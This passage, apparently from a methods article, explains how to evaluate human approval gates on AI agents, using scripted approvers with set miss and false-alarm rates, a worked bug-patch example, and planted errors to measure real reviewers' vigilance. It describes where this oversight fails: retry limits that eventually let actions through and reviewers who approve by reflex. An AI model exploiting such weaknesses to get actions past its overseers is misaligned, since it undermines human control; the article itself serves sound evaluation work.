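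Both systems eventually let an action through, after three rejections in Sah and colleagues' experiment and after one or two in JevAct. A gate with such a limit can't guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, so an experimenter should state the limit and count how often the agent reaches it.

### Bracketing the unknown reviewer

Nobody knows how closely a model imitates a human approver, so an experimenter can use several simple scripts that cover the range of possible reviewers. Two numbers describe each script: the *miss rate* m, which is the share of bad actions it approves, and the *false-alarm rate* f, which is the share of good actions it rejects. The scripts provide no information beyond approving or rejecting an action.

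Suppose an agent writes a patch for each of 100 bugs, and 60 of the patches are correct. After a rejection, the agent may try once more, and the approver reviews the new patch too. If the rejected patch was correct, the new one is correct 80 per cent of the time. If it was faulty, the new one is correct 25 per cent of the time. After another rejection, no patch goes in. On average,

bugs fixed = (1 − f) × [60 + 48f + 10(1 − m)],

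faulty patches applied = m × [40 + 12f + 30(1 − m)].

| Approver | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Bugs fixed | Faulty patches applied | No patch applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Rejects 30% at random | 70% | 30% | 54.2 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| Error-prone | 40% | 10% | 63.7 | 23.7 | 12.6 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 70.0 | 0 | 30.0 |

The arm that approves everything tests the harness. It should score the same as the fully autonomous agent, and if it doesn't, the harness may be losing approved actions, as CrewAI did. A quick run that rejects everything is also useful, because no gated action should take effect.

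The random and error-prone approvers both reject 30 of the first 100 patches, so the agent gets the same number of second attempts with either. It fixes 9.5 more bugs with the error-prone approver than with the random one, and this difference must come from which patches the approver rejects.

A perfect approver gives an upper bound on the arm's success rate. It needs the hidden test results to reject every faulty patch, as a perfect selector does in repeated sampling. With enough retries, that rate would approach pass@k.

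The example also shows that an experimenter who counted only fixed bugs would miss most of the gate's effect. Compared with approving everything, the error-prone approver adds fewer than four fixed bugs but prevents about 16 faulty patches.

These scripts require a way to judge whether each action is good. The hidden tests can provide this for a finished patch, and in τ-bench the correct final state of the database provides it for changes to records. An intermediate step, such as opening a file, often has no right answer. Gates on final edits or on changes to records are therefore the easiest to simulate. Gates on every step may need human labels for a sample of actions.

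Simulating errors as independent and random also makes the approver look more reliable than a real one would be. A person who overlooks a subtle fault once will probably overlook it again in the next patch, and a reviewer may overlook the same things as the agent, as the one in Huyut's bank probably did when counting days. A more realistic script would have the simulated approver miss subtle faults more often than obvious ones, and make the same decision whenever the agent resubmitted the same fault.

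### Setting the error rates from real reviewers

The error-prone arm is most informative when its rates come from real people. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose ways to measure how carefully people approve an agent's actions. Their draft standard would record how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the account or file that the action would affect. It also suggests occasionally planting harmless but clearly wrong actions, which the system intercepts before they run, to see how many the reviewers catch.

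Each measure helps set up the simulated arm. The share of planted errors that reviewers approve estimates the miss rate. To estimate the false-alarm rate, a second reviewer can judge which actions were good in a sample of rejected and approved ones. The experimenter can use the time per decision to account for the reviewer's work. A high rate of edits suggests that a yes-or-no script poorly models these reviewers, since they are also correcting the agent's work.

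A small number of planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of the miss rate. If reviewers approve 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 26 to 54 per cent. In the example above, with the false-alarm rate held at 10 per cent, the number of faulty patches applied would range from 16 to 30 across that interval. The number of bugs fixed would change much less, falling from about 65 to 62. The experimenter should run the arm with the miss rate set to each end of the interval as well as to the estimate.

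The planted errors should resemble the agent's own mistakes in kind and frequency. Hsu and colleagues cite automation research showing that people who supervise a competent system become slower and less attentive. A miss rate measured with an agent that errs every few minutes could therefore be far too low for one that errs once a week. People also let through errors they have noticed. In the *Magentic-UI* study of 12 users, one participant saw that the agent was looking up ticket prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway.

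Hsu and colleagues would classify a system by how its reviewers behave, even if its settings require approval for every important action. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, the system moves to a more autonomous tier. An experiment can follow the same rule. If the real reviewers approve nearly all of the planted errors, the arm whose simulated human approves everything models them best, and its results should be grouped with the autonomous agent's.
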